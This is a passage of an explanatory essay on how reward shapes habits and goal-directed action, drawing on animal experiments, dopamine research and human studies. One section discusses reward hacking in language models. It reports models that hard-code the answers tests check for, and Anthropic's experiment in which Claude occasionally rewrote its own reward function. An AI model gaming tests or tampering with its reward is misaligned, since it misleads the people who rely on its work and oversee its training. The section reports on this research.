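Suppose the woman has walked to the café 20 times and enjoyed the coffee every time. The learning rate is 0.1, and Q, H and h all started at 0. As a planner, she has concluded that the café always has coffee. Then she falls ill after drinking coffee at a friend's house and can no longer stand it. The table gives the numbers under each rule, assuming that she gets nothing she wants from any further walks.

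| What the rule stores or computes | After 20 rewarded walks | First morning after the illness | After one unrewarded walk | After ten unrewarded walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of walking, p (policy gradient, no baseline) | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Cached value, Q | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.791 | 0.306 |
| Habit strength, H | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.891 | 0.958 |
| Planned value, V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

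The planner stops at once. If she walks anyway, perhaps because a friend insists, the walk is still worth nothing to her. Under the other three rules, nothing changes before the first test.

The cached value and the habit strength are equal for the first 20 mornings because every walk earned a reward of 1. They diverge only when she walks without reward, which lowers the cached value and raises the habit strength. To weaken the habit, she has to do something else in the same situation. If she spent ten mornings at home instead, H would fall to 0.306, the value Q reaches after ten unrewarded walks.

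These numbers alone aren't enough to predict what she will do, because that also depends on her alternatives. Suppose tea at home has a steady cached value of 0.5 and she always takes the option with the higher estimate. She walks on six more mornings, as the estimate for walking falls from 0.878 to 0.467, and on the seventh she stays at home. Someone who watched her only in the second week might conclude that she stopped because she no longer liked coffee. This is why the first few responses in an extinction test are the most informative.

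### When the link between action and outcome changes

News that the café has stopped selling coffee sets the planner's probability of getting coffee by walking there, P(coffee | walk), to 0. The news does not change h, Q or H, so only the planner stays at home.

The predictions are harder to separate when she has to discover the change for herself, because a planner may also learn probabilities gradually. If she moved her estimate of P(coffee | walk) a tenth of the way towards each new result, it would fall from 1 to 0.9 after the first failure and to 0.81 after the second. Her behaviour would then look much like that of a cached-value learner, even though she was choosing by predicted outcomes.

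In the reversed test that Molinero and colleagues used, where pressing a key brought coins with a probability of 0.6 and waiting with a probability of 0.9, a cached-value learner adapts quite fast. If α is 0.1 and her estimate for waiting starts at 0, it passes 0.6 after 11 occasions of waiting, on average. The policy-gradient rule gives a similar result. If a coin counts as a reward of 1, the average change in her tendency to press on each trial is

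α p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.9)

The difference in the last bracket is ΔP, which measures contingency. Her pressing therefore declines when the contingency turns negative, though she stores no estimate of ΔP and has no belief about what causes the coins. She would keep pressing regardless only if the value-free habit acted alone.

Even an immediate response to devaluation doesn't fully show how she chose. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses a learner that uses a successor representation, a stored record of what usually follows each action. The learner multiplies this record by the current worth of what follows. After 20 walks, the record for walking and coffee would be 0.878. Once the illness makes coffee worth 0, the product is 0 and she stays at home. Her walking depended on the coffee's current value, so it was goal-directed in that respect, but she never thought through the steps from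 her door to the cup.

A different kind of news would leave such a record unchanged. Suppose a friend drives her to the café one afternoon and she sees that it now sells only juice. If she plans, she can combine this with her knowledge that the walk leads to the café and infer that walking there won't get her coffee. But the stored link between walking and coffee stays at 0.878 until she walks there again.

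### How a plan can turn into a habit

Animals and people sometimes keep performing a well-practised action after its outcome has lost its appeal, and the rules can explain this effect of practice in two ways. *Predictive representations* describes an account in which the brain runs planning and cached-value learning side by side and uses whichever is more reliable. Planning has the advantage early in training, when cached values are still far from their final level. The cached value is 0.122 short of that level after 20 rewarded walks but only 0.005 short after 50, so long practice favours the cached value.

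*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, gives the second explanation. It describes a habit system that keeps count of every action a person performs in a situation, including actions her goal-directed system chose. This explanation needs no comparison of reliability. If she plans the same walk every morning, the walk becomes a habit. She first walked there because she wanted coffee, but later the front door and the time of day are enough to prompt the walk.

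Their simulation follows a learner with two actions through a reversal. For the first 1,000 trials, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, and then the probabilities switch. The goal-directed system soon assigns B the higher value. The habit system favours A until long after the reversal, and shifts to B only once the learner has been choosing B consistently. Each choice depends on a weighted mixture of the two systems. The weight on the goal-directed system shrinks as habits strengthen, then grows again after the reversal, when following that system would bring more reward than the learner is getting.

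The reliability account and the repetition account disagree about unrewarded practice. If habits are cached values, repeating an action without reward should weaken it, but if they are value-free, repetition should strengthen it. Support for the value-free model first came from computer simulations, not tests on living creatures, as the Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) noted. A simulation can show that the value-free rule would produce known effects, such as persistence after devaluation, but the cached-value rule produces persistence too. More direct evidence has come since. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that people who had chosen an option more often in training later showed stronger habits for it, and *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*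 reports a matching signal in mice.

If Miller and colleagues are right, cached values belong with planning, since both involve choosing actions by their expected value. The psychologists who classed cached values as habits did so because they are inflexible. A cached value isn't a goal under either grouping, because it doesn't represent an outcome.

Planning can also turn into habit as an agent grows more certain. Miller and colleagues describe a model by Friston and colleagues in which an agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze, with a reward in either the left or the right arm. A cue at the bottom shows which arm holds the reward. An agent that just picks an arm fails half the time, while one that represents its own uncertainty visits the cue first. If the reward then stays in the same arm for about twenty trials, the agent stops checking the cue and goes straight to the reward,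 and this direct route can become a habit. Visiting the cue looks like a search for information, but it could also be explained by reinforcement, since the reward came a step later and could have strengthened the detour. That explanation needs a rule that credits earlier actions for a delayed reward, which the law of effect in its simple form lacks.

### What the strengthened thoughts are about

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that reward changes the learner, and that this leaves open what the changed learner will want. It is natural to assume that a trained agent wants reward, because textbooks commonly describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise it.

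His main example is a man who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste sets off a reward signal in his brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the meal more likely in similar situations. He may have been thinking that it would be fun to see his friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby. Those thoughts grow stronger, though neither is about reward. If he had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would feel, that thought would have grown stronger instead, and after many such meals he might have come to care about reward for its own sake.

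By "reward", Turner means the signal in the brain. In the ordinary sense, the reward is the pizza, which the man may want very much. Turner argues that reinforcement can give someone goals, and that these goals may be about friends and pizza. This is close to Dretske's view that reinforcement gives beliefs and desires their influence, so Turner's argument does not support Alexander's claim that goals are a convenient fiction.

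The argument fits the policy-gradient rule best, because there the reward changes the tendency to act but plays no part in the choice. It fits cached-value learning less well, because someone who always takes the option with the highest Q chooses by an estimate of reward, even if she never thinks about reward. Whether it fits a planner depends on whether she values the pizza or the feeling it gives her.

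Turner also answers the argument that a learner selected for getting reward must end up aiming at reward. He points out that evolution selected organisms for leaving descendants but did not produce organisms that aim to have as many descendants as possible. Selection also favours whatever reliably accompanies reward. If a child gets praise every time she tidies her room, she may come to want either praise or a tidy room, since both wants would have earned the same praise. Her parents could find out which she wants by checking whether she tidies when she thinks nobody will know.

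Turner also discusses proofs that certain learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. These proofs assume that the value of a distant reward spreads back to every situation from which the learner could reach it. If people learned that way, he says, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for the pleasure of cocaine. Most people never try the drug, so its reward never affects them. The example shows that a large reward can exist without drawing people towards it, but it doesn't show what keeps them away. A person who plans would also avoid cocaine if she foresaw addiction and wanted to avoid it.

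### What people's choices show about reward

Turner asks why people don't usually "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward system directly and give up everything else. He answers that people learn to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and can see that wireheading would turn them into someone who no longer cared. This explanation depends on planning, because the dog owner predicts what wireheading would do to her and rejects it because of what she values now.

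That makes it hard to extend the essay's argument to people without qualification. In a note added in 2023, Turner wrote that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. He expected similar conclusions for many learners that plan, but thought this would depend heavily on how much of the choice came from search at the time of choosing. People plainly do search when making important decisions. Someone choosing between two jobs has held neither, so she has no stored value for either, and she imagines the commute, the colleagues and the pay.

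But people can plan for an outcome without planning for reward. People sometimes give up their lives to save others, and many say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any pleasant experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Both seem to show that people value things they have learned to value through reward, such as their families, and not the reward itself.

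Some critics of Turner hold that people do seek reward, but inaccurately. On their view, a man refuses the machine because the thought of abandoning his family is so painful that it outweighs the pleasures he can imagine. He adds up future rewards but gives too much weight to the most vivid one. This is possible, but it needs independent evidence. If a critic can explain every refusal of pleasure by the pain of imagining the alternative, no choice could count against the claim that people seek reward. A better test would offer the man a pill that made him forget his family as he entered the machine, so that he would never feel the loss. If he still refused, his reason could not be the distress he expected to feel inside, though it might be distress at the moment of choosing.

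The critics have a stronger case with smaller pleasures. Turner himself suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He concludes that people usually care about their experiences to some degree. This is a guess about a hypothetical choice, but if it is right, the man in the restaurant wants something close to reward as well as friends and pizza.

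It is also hard to use people as evidence for what reinforcement produces, because human brains do more than learn from reward. Natural selection may have directly given people a fear of death or an attachment to their children. If a mother gives up every comfort for her child, her sacrifice shows that she isn't simply after reward, but it doesn't show that reward taught her to love the child.

### When simple reinforcement trains a planner

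Another reply is that the training rule does not settle how the trained system makes its choices. In a game with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, an engineer could use a policy-gradient rule to train a small network with no memory until it always pulls the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, and it takes many more rounds of training to undo what it learned.

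Now suppose the engineer uses the same rule on a network that receives a record of its recent pulls and payoffs. During training, she often switches which lever pays. When training ends, she freezes the network, so reward can no longer change its connections. The left lever then stops paying. The network pulls it a few more times, then switches to the right one. Reinforcement has produced a network with its own faster way of learning, which researchers call learned reinforcement learning or meta-reinforcement learning.

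Switching levers after a few failures doesn't prove that the network plans, because the fixed rule "after five failures, change levers" would produce the same pulls. But the example does show that a simple training rule need not produce a simple system. Evolution has no foresight and still produced people who can think several moves ahead in Go. Likewise, even if neuroscientists found that the brain changes its connections by a policy-gradient rule, people might still use those connections to plan. Planning can also produce a simple response, as when a learner plans carefully to find a good action and then stores it as a response that takes little computation.

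### Reward hacking in language models

The argument has had a practical test in language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers often train with reinforcement learning. These models sometimes cheat by, for example, giving the exact answers that the tests check for instead of writing a program that works. People call this reward hacking, and some took it as proof that Turner was wrong.

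In a later essay, Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing in the test answers. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates the reward. He says that people have observed almost entirely specification gaming in models, which his 2022 essay was not about. As evidence, he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

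That result is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing. Someone who works only for money may never think of robbing the payroll office. Turner accepts that a model could choose actions because they maximise reward without touching the reward function, and that nobody knows how to test reliably for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or might be seeking reward as a means to something else.

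Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a learner couldn't come to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have the idea of reward. He still thinks this applies to people, who value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Language models, however, are trained on text that discusses reward before reinforcement begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

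He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement alone will not produce a reward optimiser. The prediction would fail only if a model chose a higher reward signal over completing its task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself. A model that cared only about its score but never interfered with the scoring would therefore not disprove it.

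## Animal experiments that separate habit from purpose

An experimenter can control an animal's whole history with a reward. She can set how often a rat earns a food by pressing a lever, make that food repellent within a few days, and then count how often the rat presses. Nobody can do this with a café customer, so most of the evidence about how habits differ from goal-directed actions first came from cats, rats and mice.

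### Cats in puzzle boxes

In the late 1890s Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates with food outside. Each crate's door opened when the cat did one particular thing, such as pulling a loop or turning a button. A cat new to a crate clawed, bit and pushed at everything until it happened to open the door. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, and 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds on its next four attempts. After about twenty attempts it got out in ten seconds or less.

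Thorndike argued from the shape of this curve that the cat learned gradually. If it had suddenly understood that the loop opened the door, its escape times should have dropped at once and stayed low. Instead they fell unevenly over many attempts, as he would expect if each escape strengthened the successful act a little. He also let some cats out only when they licked or scratched themselves, though neither act has any mechanical connection with a door. The cats learned this too, but the lick eventually shrank to a faint gesture.

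The curves are good evidence against sudden insight in those boxes. But the cats could seldom see how the latch worked, so even a clever animal had to find the solution by trial and error. An animal that slowly revised its estimate of how likely each act was to open the door would also have improved gradually.

### A maze learned without food

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the dispute that followed. Both sides agreed that rats in a maze make fewer errors and reach the food sooner with practice. Stimulus-response theorists compared the learner to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this account was much too simple and argued that rats build something like a map of the maze.

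In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 junctions once a day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the results for three groups over 22 days. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group performed as well as the first from day 12 on.

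These rats first found food at the end of the maze on day 11, so by the start of day 12 they had been rewarded only once. If reward simply strengthened the turns that preceded it, one meal should have brought a small improvement, and it should have strengthened that day's wrong turns along with the right ones. A simple cached-value learner would also have improved slowly, because if value spreads back one junction per run, it takes about 14 runs to get from the food to the entrance. A value-free habit would have kept the rats wandering as before. The most likely explanation is that they had learned the layout during the ten days without food and began to use it once they had a reason to, which psychologists call latent learning.

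The comparison is less tidy than textbooks suggest, because Tolman and Honzik took two of the three groups from an earlier study. The rats without food also improved somewhat, perhaps because leaving the maze was a small reward. That reward could have taught them part of the route, but it doesn't easily explain the sudden change after the first meal. The rats also may not have thought through the route at each junction. They could instead have used a successor representation, a stored record of what usually follows each place, which would also let new food at the end change the value of every earlier turn. Either way, they had learned something about where the turns led without food as a reward.

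### Rats that went off their food

Tolman and Honzik had changed what the maze contained, but in 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed what the animal wanted. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whether or not they pressed it. The foods were sugar pellets and ordinary mixed pellets, and the experimenters varied which one the lever produced from rat to rat. The rats then ate both foods with no lever available, and lithium chloride injections made half of them ill after the food they had earned and half after the other food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever for an extinction test.

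The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those that had developed an aversion to the free food. Both groups had eaten both foods and suffered the same illness, so neither a general upset nor a dislike of the box can explain the difference. Illness had never followed a press, so neither direct strengthening nor a cached value explains it.

A year later, Adams varied how much the rats practiced. Some rats earned 100 pellets by pressing and others earned 500 before he paired the pellets with illness. In the extinction test, the rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than comparison rats that still liked the pellets. The rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their comparison group, though they too had learned to dislike the pellets.

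Together, the two results are hard to explain with only one mechanism. If strengthening alone controlled the press, the rats with less practice should also have kept pressing, and if planning alone did, the rats with more practice should have slowed down. A rat seems to press for the food at first and, after enough practice, in response to the lever. Adams's result doesn't show what kind of habit the practice produced.

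### When practice makes a habit and when it doesn't

Besides practice, the schedule matters, meaning the rule for which presses earn food. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets food after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time, and the next press collects it. Both schedules can deliver the same amount of food, but pressing faster earns much more food only on the ratio schedule.

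Suppose a rat presses once every three seconds on average. On a ratio schedule that requires 30 presses for each food delivery, food arrives every 90 seconds, and pressing twice as fast shortens that to 45. On an interval schedule, where food becomes available 90 seconds after the last delivery, the rat collects it roughly every 93 seconds, and pressing twice as fast shortens that only to about 91.5. The rat can easily detect that more pressing brings more food on the ratio schedule, but can barely detect it on the interval schedule.

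Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, describe a theory in which an animal's pressing stays goal-directed while the animal experiences a strong correlation between how fast it presses and how fast food arrives. Interval schedules weaken this correlation. Long practice does too, because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it never experiences the effect of pressing at a different rate. A second lever makes the rates of pressing and food vary more, because a rat working one lever earns no food from the other. In an earlier experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, rats that chose between two levers for two foods still responded to devaluation after extensive training on an interval schedule, whereas rats that had one lever and received the other food free formed habits.

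Hu and colleagues asked whether a second lever would keep rats from forming habits even if they could never choose between the two. They gave 24 rats two levers that appeared one at a time, one for food pellets and one for vanilla-flavoured sugar water. On average, food became available every 15 seconds for half of the rats (the rich group) and every 90 seconds for the other half (the lean group). After 15 days of training, the researchers paired one of the foods with illness.

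In the extinction test, lean rats pressed less on the lever for the food they now disliked, while rich rats showed no such difference. This looks like a habit in the rich group alone, though the difference between the groups in the effect of devaluation was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The rich rats had also earned about three times as many rewards. A second experiment therefore changed the length of the training periods so that the lean rats earned more, and a third gave each rat one rich and one lean lever for the same food.

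| Experiment | Schedule | Rewards earned in training | Pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rich, both levers | About 1,400 | No clear drop |
| 1 | Lean, both levers | About 470 | Drops |
| 2 | Rich, both levers | About 470 | Drops |
| 2 | Lean, both levers | About 1,400 | Drops |
| 3 | Rich lever | About 235 | Drops |
| 3 | Lean lever | About 700 | Drops |

Signs of habit appeared only when rewards were both frequent and very numerous. In the second experiment, the lean rats earned about 700 rewards on each lever, more than the 500 that had been enough to produce a habit in Adams's work, but they still pressed less for the food they disliked. So no fixed number of rewarded presses turns an action into a habit.

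In the third experiment, every rat in the devalued group had stopped eating the pellets by the last day of the illness treatment. These rats still pressed somewhat, and relative to their earlier rate they pressed more on the rich lever. Devaluation also had a larger effect on the rich lever. Hu and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that frequent reward strengthens the goal-directed and habitual tendencies at the same time, so both can contribute to a single press. This fits the data better than a complete switch from goal to habit, because a rat that had switched wouldn't slow down at all, and a rat that hadn't would have no reason to keep pressing.

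In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) kept the schedule constant and varied only the amount of practice. They fixed each mouse's head in place, so that researchers could later image its brain cells during the task, and put two levers within reach of its forelegs. Pressing one lever produced a tone and then a small drink of chocolate or vanilla Ensure, a sweet nutrition shake. Once the mice had learned to press, they all trained on an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds, some for two days and others for seven.

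Before one test, the mice drank as much as they wanted of the flavour they had been earning. Before another, they drank the other flavour, which was equally filling but left the earned flavour attractive. The mice with two days' training pressed much less after the earned flavour than after the other. The mice with seven days' training pressed about equally after either drink.

The researchers then made pressing delay the drink instead of producing it. For an hour, a drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with less training soon pressed less. The mice with more training kept pressing and so got fewer drinks, and they still pressed more than the other mice in a test without drinks the next day.

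This second result helps narrow down the kind of habit. If a cached value was driving the pressing, that value should have fallen during an hour in which every press delayed the drink. The animals kept pressing for the whole session, which fits better with a link between the lever and pressing that doesn't depend on reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a cached value can fall slowly if the learning rate is low.

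### A craving with no pleasant memory behind it

In all these experiments the experimenter made something good less attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the reverse. They ran a thin tube into the mouths of 12 rats. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of sugar solution. When a second lever appeared with a different sound, the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as strong as seawater. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats came to sniff and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

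After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any squirts. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats hurried over and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever.

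No past reward explains this, because that lever had only ever signaled something disgusting and the rats had not yet tasted strong salt in their new state. A cached value for the lever would have been negative. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a planner that relied on remembered pleasures would also struggle, since the rats had no memory of strong salt tasting good. They apparently remembered that this lever meant salt, and salt had a new value because of their bodily state. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, the lever had lost most of its attraction, though they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

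Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which the brain's current state alters a learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue. Leaving out rewards further in the future, it is

attraction of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the value the rat learned for the cue, and κ (kappa) represents the state of its brain. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and salt shortage raises κ to 10, the attraction becomes −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the rat approaches. But if κ rose for every cue, the third lever should have become attractive too, with a value of 2.3. The formula works only if κ rises specifically for the salt cue, which requires the rat to remember what each lever signals.

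The rats' approach to the lever was a Pavlovian response, however, rather than a goal-directed action. A cue produces a Pavlovian response because of what the cue predicts, whatever the response itself achieves. Approaching the lever had never brought the rats salt and didn't bring it now. The experiment shows that what an animal wants can change without any new reward, but not that the animal chose an action to get what it wanted.

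The evidence on actions is mixed. Robinson and Berridge cite reports that salt-deprived rats do not work for salt until they have tasted it while deprived, but also a report that such rats press more on a lever previously paired with salt. If the first finding is typical, a rat's goal-directed actions depend on how good it remembers an outcome being, and its cravings can change before those actions do.

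The salt lever also suggests another explanation for Adams and Dickinson's result. Perhaps their rats were attracted to the lever because it went with food, and after the illness it attracted them less. Devaluation would then have changed a Pavlovian response, and the result would not show whether the rats knew what pressing did. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this in 1996 with a single pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. They approached the same pole in both cases, so its attraction cannot explain which way they pushed.

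### Two regions of the striatum

If habit and goal-directed action are separate processes, brain damage might remove one and leave the other. Henry Yin and colleagues tested this in rats by damaging parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

In 2004 they damaged the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, before training rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule. After long training, intact rats kept pressing even when illness had made the sugar unpleasant. The damaged rats pressed less, as lightly trained rats do. In 2005 the team damaged the rear of the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, in rats trained with two levers and two foods. Intact rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of, and less on a lever whose food had begun to arrive whether or not they pressed it. The damaged rats did not cut back in either case,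 though they could still press.

Each kind of damage therefore removed the form of control that the other spared. This is easier to explain if a healthy rat has two systems that can each produce the same lever press, and hard to explain if habit is just low-effort planning or goal-directed action is just a weak habit.

Permanent damage before training can't show whether the dorsolateral striatum is needed to carry out a habit or only to form one. Manusky and colleagues therefore made the cells of that region respond to a drug that silences them, and gave the drug only before the tests. Mice with seven days' training then behaved like mice with two. They pressed the lever less for a flavour they had already had their fill of, and held back when pressing delayed the drink. Control mice, whose cells had not been changed, received the same drug and went on pressing, so the drug alone didn't cause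 the effect. The mice had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, even while habit controlled their pressing.

### Dopamine as a signal of surprise

If the law of effect is right, some physical event must strengthen the rewarded behavior. In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the signal for this. They drew on recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due.

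This matches a reward prediction error, extended so that it applies at every moment:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

V is the reward the animal expects from a given moment on, and r is the reward it receives. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on. Before learning, the light does not change the expected reward, so the error is 0 when the light appears and 1 when the juice arrives. After learning, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 when the light appears and 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. If no juice comes, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, which is the dip.

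The extended rule also helps with the problem of delayed reward in Thorndike's law. Suppose a woman walks ten minutes to a café. The counter first gains value from the coffee. Reaching the counter then rewards walking the last stretch of street, and after many mornings the value spreads back to her front door, so each step is reinforced without a ten-minute delay.

*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how the dopamine signal could reinforce behavior. After an unexpected reward, cells release dopamine in the striatum, where it strengthens the connections that were active immediately before. This is close to Thorndike's law at the level of cells. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that, in this theory, an animal learns only how much reward to expect from a cue. Robinson and Berridge's rats could not have used that amount to work out which lever meant salt.

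Newer recordings suggest that dopamine signals more than errors in predicting reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from rats that learned which neutral cues went together before any of the cues signalled reward. Dopamine followed errors in predicting these neutral cues as well as reward, both in the nucleus accumbens and in the dorsomedial striatum, which Yin's rats needed for goal-directed action. Later, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also reflected value that the rats could only have inferred. Signals like these could help an animal learn the layout of its world, as Tolman's rats seem to have done.

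*Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* mentions another interpretation of the original signal, a proposal that the fast burst of dopamine helps an animal pick out surprising events that its own actions may have caused. Dopamine would then help the animal discover what an action does, which a goal-directed agent needs to know. So finding a prediction error in the brain doesn't show that the animal learns only by strengthening rewarded actions.

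### A signal that teaches repetition

A value-free habit would need a different signal that responds to surprising actions but not to reward. Greenstreet and colleagues, in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for such a signal in mice. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a port on the left or right for water. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, where it is known to follow reward, and in the tail of the striatum.

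In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and fell when reward didn't come. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and barely reacted to the water reward. This movement signal shrank as training went on, even after the researchers accounted for changes in how fast and how sharply the mice turned, so movement alone didn't explain it. The signal was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made to the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal again. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual didn't significantly change the signal.

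An action prediction error has these properties. It is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. In the value-free habit rule, this error is the term 1 − H, where H is the habit's present strength and 1 is its full strength. In the café example, the error falls from 1 on the first walk to 0.122 after 20 walks, whether the coffee was good or bad.

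To test whether mice learn from the signal, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. They did this as the mouse made its choice, on trials where the sound pointed to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulation. The stimulation did not make them more likely to choose that side on the trials when the light was on, so it seems to have changed what they learned rather than how they moved. Triggering dopamine when the outcome arrived did not have this effect. The mice also neither sought out nor avoided places where the researchers triggered dopamine release, so they probably did not find it pleasant.

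As in Collins's simulations, repetition alone could not have taught the task. In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only the action prediction error never improved. A learner with only the reward prediction error did improve, but more slowly than one with both. Similarly, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect on the mice early in training, and consistently affected their choices only once they were more than 65 per cent correct. Reward apparently guided the early choices, and repetition then strengthened them.

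This is the best physical evidence so far that practice can strengthen an action regardless of its value. It doesn't show that the trained choices were habits in the strict sense, which would require testing whether the mice kept making them after they stopped wanting water. It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may have the same function, but they found dopamine that did respond to reward just in front of the tail, in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum. The tail also responds to threats, and they don't yet know how the movement and threat signals work together.

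### From rats to people

Skinner and other behaviourists applied laws they had found in rats and pigeons to people. That step depended on the animals having no goals, but Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less when they had learned to dislike the food it produced. The theory that reward only strengthens the responses it follows therefore fails even for rats, the animal it suited best. People have the same brain regions and much more cortex, so it would be odd if they were less able than rats to act for an outcome.

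The findings about habits probably apply to people too, because we may well have the same brain machinery. Monkeys have a region that corresponds to the tail of the mouse striatum, with dopamine cells that also don't respond to differences in reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys keep the associations stored there for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

Animal experiments cannot show how much of a person's day is governed by habit. A laboratory rat is hungry, lives in a bare cage and has one or two levers to press. Hu and colleagues used only male rats and kept them at 85 per cent of normal weight. Even in such a cage, a second lever or infrequent food was often enough to keep lever-pressing goal-directed, and people usually have far more than two options. On the other hand, people repeat some acts for decades, longer than any rat has practised anything.

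People can also learn from words. An experimenter has to make a rat ill to make it value a food pellet less, and the rat may have to taste salt before it will work to get it. A person whose doctor tells her that she is short of salt can buy some before tasting any. Experiments on rats can show little about how much being told something like this changes an action she has practised for years.

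## Laboratory tests for habits in people

After enough practice, Adams's rats kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. Researchers expected people to do the same, so they gave volunteers one or several days of practice at a simple task before a devaluation test. One experiment found the same pattern in people. Attempts to replicate this result failed, and researchers now disagree about whether the volunteers who kept pressing had formed habits or still wanted the reward.

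### Three days of pressing for snacks

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had 31 people press keys for snacks while lying in a brain scanner. Each abstract picture on the screen went with one key and one snack, either M&Ms or Fritos corn chips. A snack became available every ten seconds on average, an interval schedule of the kind that favours habits in rats. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed, and returned to the keys for an extinction test.

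People with one day of training pressed less for the snack they were full of, while people with three days kept pressing for it. The scans also showed that activity at the back of the putamen, part of the dorsolateral striatum, rose with practice. Yin's rats needed the dorsolateral striatum to form habits, so the scans seemed consistent with the key presses. But it is unclear whether the people with more of this activity were the ones who kept pressing. The groups were also small, which can make an effect look larger than it is.

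### Five failures

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that all failed to produce stronger habits through longer training.

In two of the experiments, people acted to avoid something unpleasant. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Still pressing the pedal for that wrist counted as a habit, and students with more practice were no more likely to do it. The other experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks and had the same result. In a third experiment, 43 people practised responding to some pictures for three days and to others for one, then had to respond only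 when the outcome was still worth something. They did equally well with both sets.

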